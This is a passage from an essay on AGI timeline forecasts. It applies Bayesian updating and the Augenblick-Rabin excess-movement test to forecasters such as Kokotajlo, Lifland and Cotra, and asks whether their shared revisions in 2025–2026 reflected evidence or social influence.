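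A commenter on the newsletter complained that *AI 2027* tells two stories, one of fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap after that. The commenter argued that correctly predicting the ordinary progress doesn't make the leap more likely. The gradings cover only the years before the leap.

A good year of benchmark scores should change a forecast only a little. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and the year's scores were 1.2 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Her odds rise from 0.43 to 0.51, a probability of 34%. A much larger change would require scores that people with late dates had thought very unlikely, but in Epoch AI's survey the forecasts of people with early and late dates were too close for that.

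Accuracy is also weak evidence of how people reached their views. A newcomer who copied Kokotajlo's forecast in 2025 would have received the same grades as him without looking at any evidence.

### How far a forecast should swing

Forecasters' revisions offer another kind of evidence, which is usable without knowing when AGI will arrive. A rational forecaster shouldn't expect her probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2027, to rise or fall on average. If she expects it to be higher next month, she already has reason to raise it today. Her median date for AGI, however, can still move predictably later as years pass without AGI.

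By this rule, Kokotajlo should have moved his date partway as soon as he said, in December 2025, that he expected his next review to make it earlier. He may only have meant that an earlier date was the most likely result, which is consistent with the rule if he also saw a smaller chance of a large move later.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin developed a related test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure the uncertainty in a probability p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero when the forecaster is sure either way. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability. For a rational forecaster, movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal on average.

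The proof is short. Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's. Since she can't predict the direction of the change, the average of q, written E[q], must be p. The expected movement is then

E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

and the expected reduction in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

News that changes someone's mind should also, on average, leave her more certain. If she keeps changing her mind by large amounts and remains as unsure as ever, she is probably doing something wrong.

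Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 50%, lowers it to 30% and then 15% during a pessimistic year, and raises it back to 50% after some striking results.

| Revision | Squared movement | Uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 0.5 | – | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 to 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| 0.15 to 0.5 | 0.1225 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.185 | Reduction: 0 |

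Her movement is 0.185 and her uncertainty hasn't fallen at all. A rational forecaster could still get this result through bad luck, because movement and the fall in uncertainty have to match only on average. If her 15% is a good estimate, the chance that she ever returns to 50% is at most 30%. AGI would arrive in half of the cases where she does, and those arrivals can't make up more than 15% of all cases. By the same reasoning, her chance of falling from 50% to 15% in the first place was at most 59%. Up to 18% of rational forecasters could therefore fall from 50% to 15% and then return to 50%.

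AGI forecasters are all answering one question with largely the same evidence, so twenty of them revising their forecasts in the same way may provide little more evidence than one. Twenty such revisions would be overwhelming evidence if the forecasters were answering unrelated questions.

The test is also hard to apply to the published record, because most forecasters give median dates and have changed milestones and conditions along the way. Greenblatt did publish two probabilities for the same event. In 2025 he cut his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. His movement was 0.01 and his uncertainty fell by 0.06, so the revision showed no excess movement. Lifland gave AGI by 2027 a 15–20% chance in June 2025, and in November 2026 he and his colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of it arriving before 2028. His uncertainty grew, which would count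 towards excess movement, but the second forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down much and the first may not.

Even clear excess movement wouldn't show that other people had caused it. A forecaster who reads only benchmark results and overreacts to each one would fail the test just as badly as one who follows her friends. Something similar happened with forecasts of FrontierMath results. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it afterwards. The forecasts became more accurate after the announcement, but moved about a third further than they should have. Respondents filled in the survey individually, though many had no doubt read other people's reactions to o3 first.

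Social influence can also make forecasts move too little. Lifland's median moved earlier in each of the five revisions he recorded between 2021 and April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going earlier would have been about 3%. He was most likely updating too slowly, perhaps because he was cautious by temperament or because he was staying close to people with later dates. His later reversals in 2025 and 2026 look more like overreaction.

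### Moving together

A chart posted on LessWrong and the FutureSearch blog in April 2026 traced individual forecasters from 2023 onwards. Following individuals avoids the problem that a group's median can move because different people answer. The chart includes only people who had published at least two dated forecasts, with some indication of uncertainty and a roughly similar definition of AGI.

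| Period | Direction | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | Most moved earlier | A few, including Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded Mechanize with Erdil |
| During 2025 | Most moved later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Wildeford | Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours |
| January to April 2026 | Everyone who made a new forecast moved earlier | None |

The chart is rough. Its creator rounded the forecasts to four dates, guessed at many of the ranges and acknowledged treating even the superhuman coder as AGI. It shows Amodei's timeline lengthening in 2025, although his public statements had changed very little. People whose views haven't changed have less reason to publish a new date, so the chart may make the swings look more unanimous than they were.

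The common direction is still too strong to be a coincidence. If ten people revised their forecasts independently, with even odds of moving them earlier or later, all ten would move them earlier about once in a thousand times. They might have been responding to the same news or to one another. The chart's creator was openly responding to others, at least partly, and wrote that the pattern of their revisions was a reason to move immediately.

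The timing of forecast revisions is one way to tell evidence from social influence. If forecasters are responding to evidence, their revisions should cluster after new models and measurements, and bigger surprises should produce bigger revisions. Social influence would instead lead forecasters to revise after prominent people do, even in months without new models or measurements.

The two moves towards earlier dates fit the news explanation fairly well. Ajeya Cotra wrote down her predictions for 2026 on 14 January, and by early March her forecast for time horizons on software tasks already looked much too low, she reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). Because she had recorded the forecast, readers can see that the measurements exceeded it, whatever her colleagues were saying. Her less numerical predictions took more judgement to score. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence,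 2026), she describes deciding that AI had disproved her prediction that it couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal, then finding the case more ambiguous.

New evidence explains the move towards later dates during 2025 less well. GPT-5 and METR's trial were real news, but new measurements accounted for only about an eighth of the change in the AI Futures Project's model, and benchmark scores kept rising quickly all year. The move could have come from people sharing better arguments rather than better data, and the corrections to the April model were good arguments. Still, if social influence had a large effect on anyone's dates, I would look for it first in this period.

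The timing of forecast changes can't by itself show whether evidence or social influence caused them, because people start discussing every important release within hours. Forecasters outside AI safety offer a useful comparison, since they see the same models but have different social circles. The ordinary AI researchers in Grace's surveys moved their forecasts earlier between 2022 and 2024, as people in AI safety did. Metaculus forecasts moved later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026, though only by about a year the second time. That outsiders moved in the same direction as people in AI safety suggests both groups were responding to the same news. The smaller shift on Metaculus in 2026 could mean that people in AI safety amplified one another's reactions, or that they had followed the evidence more closely. Metaculus users also read many of the same blogs, so they are only partly outsiders.

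Kokotajlo and Lifland have worked together for years and read each other's arguments before almost anyone else does, yet their forecasts suggest that close contact alone is not enough to produce agreement. Their AGI medians came much closer together between 2024 and early 2025, but then stayed about four years apart through the first half of 2026. When a reader pointed out the gap in August, Lifland agreed that it was somewhat concerning, and a teammate wrote that they should discuss it more. Another reader preferred a group whose members felt no pressure to agree.

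The best evidence would come from forecasts that people write down before they talk to each other. Suppose a forecaster privately gives AGI by the end of 2027 a 40% chance. She reads METR's assessment alone and writes down 55%, then hears her colleagues' numbers and writes down 65%. The first 15 points are her response to the evidence and the last 10 are her response to other people, though her colleagues may have given her good reasons along with their numbers. The five days between METR's assessment of Anthropic and the AI Futures Project's November update would have been an ideal time to keep such a record. The team's published range of 35–65% doesn't show what each member's forecast was before they discussed it.
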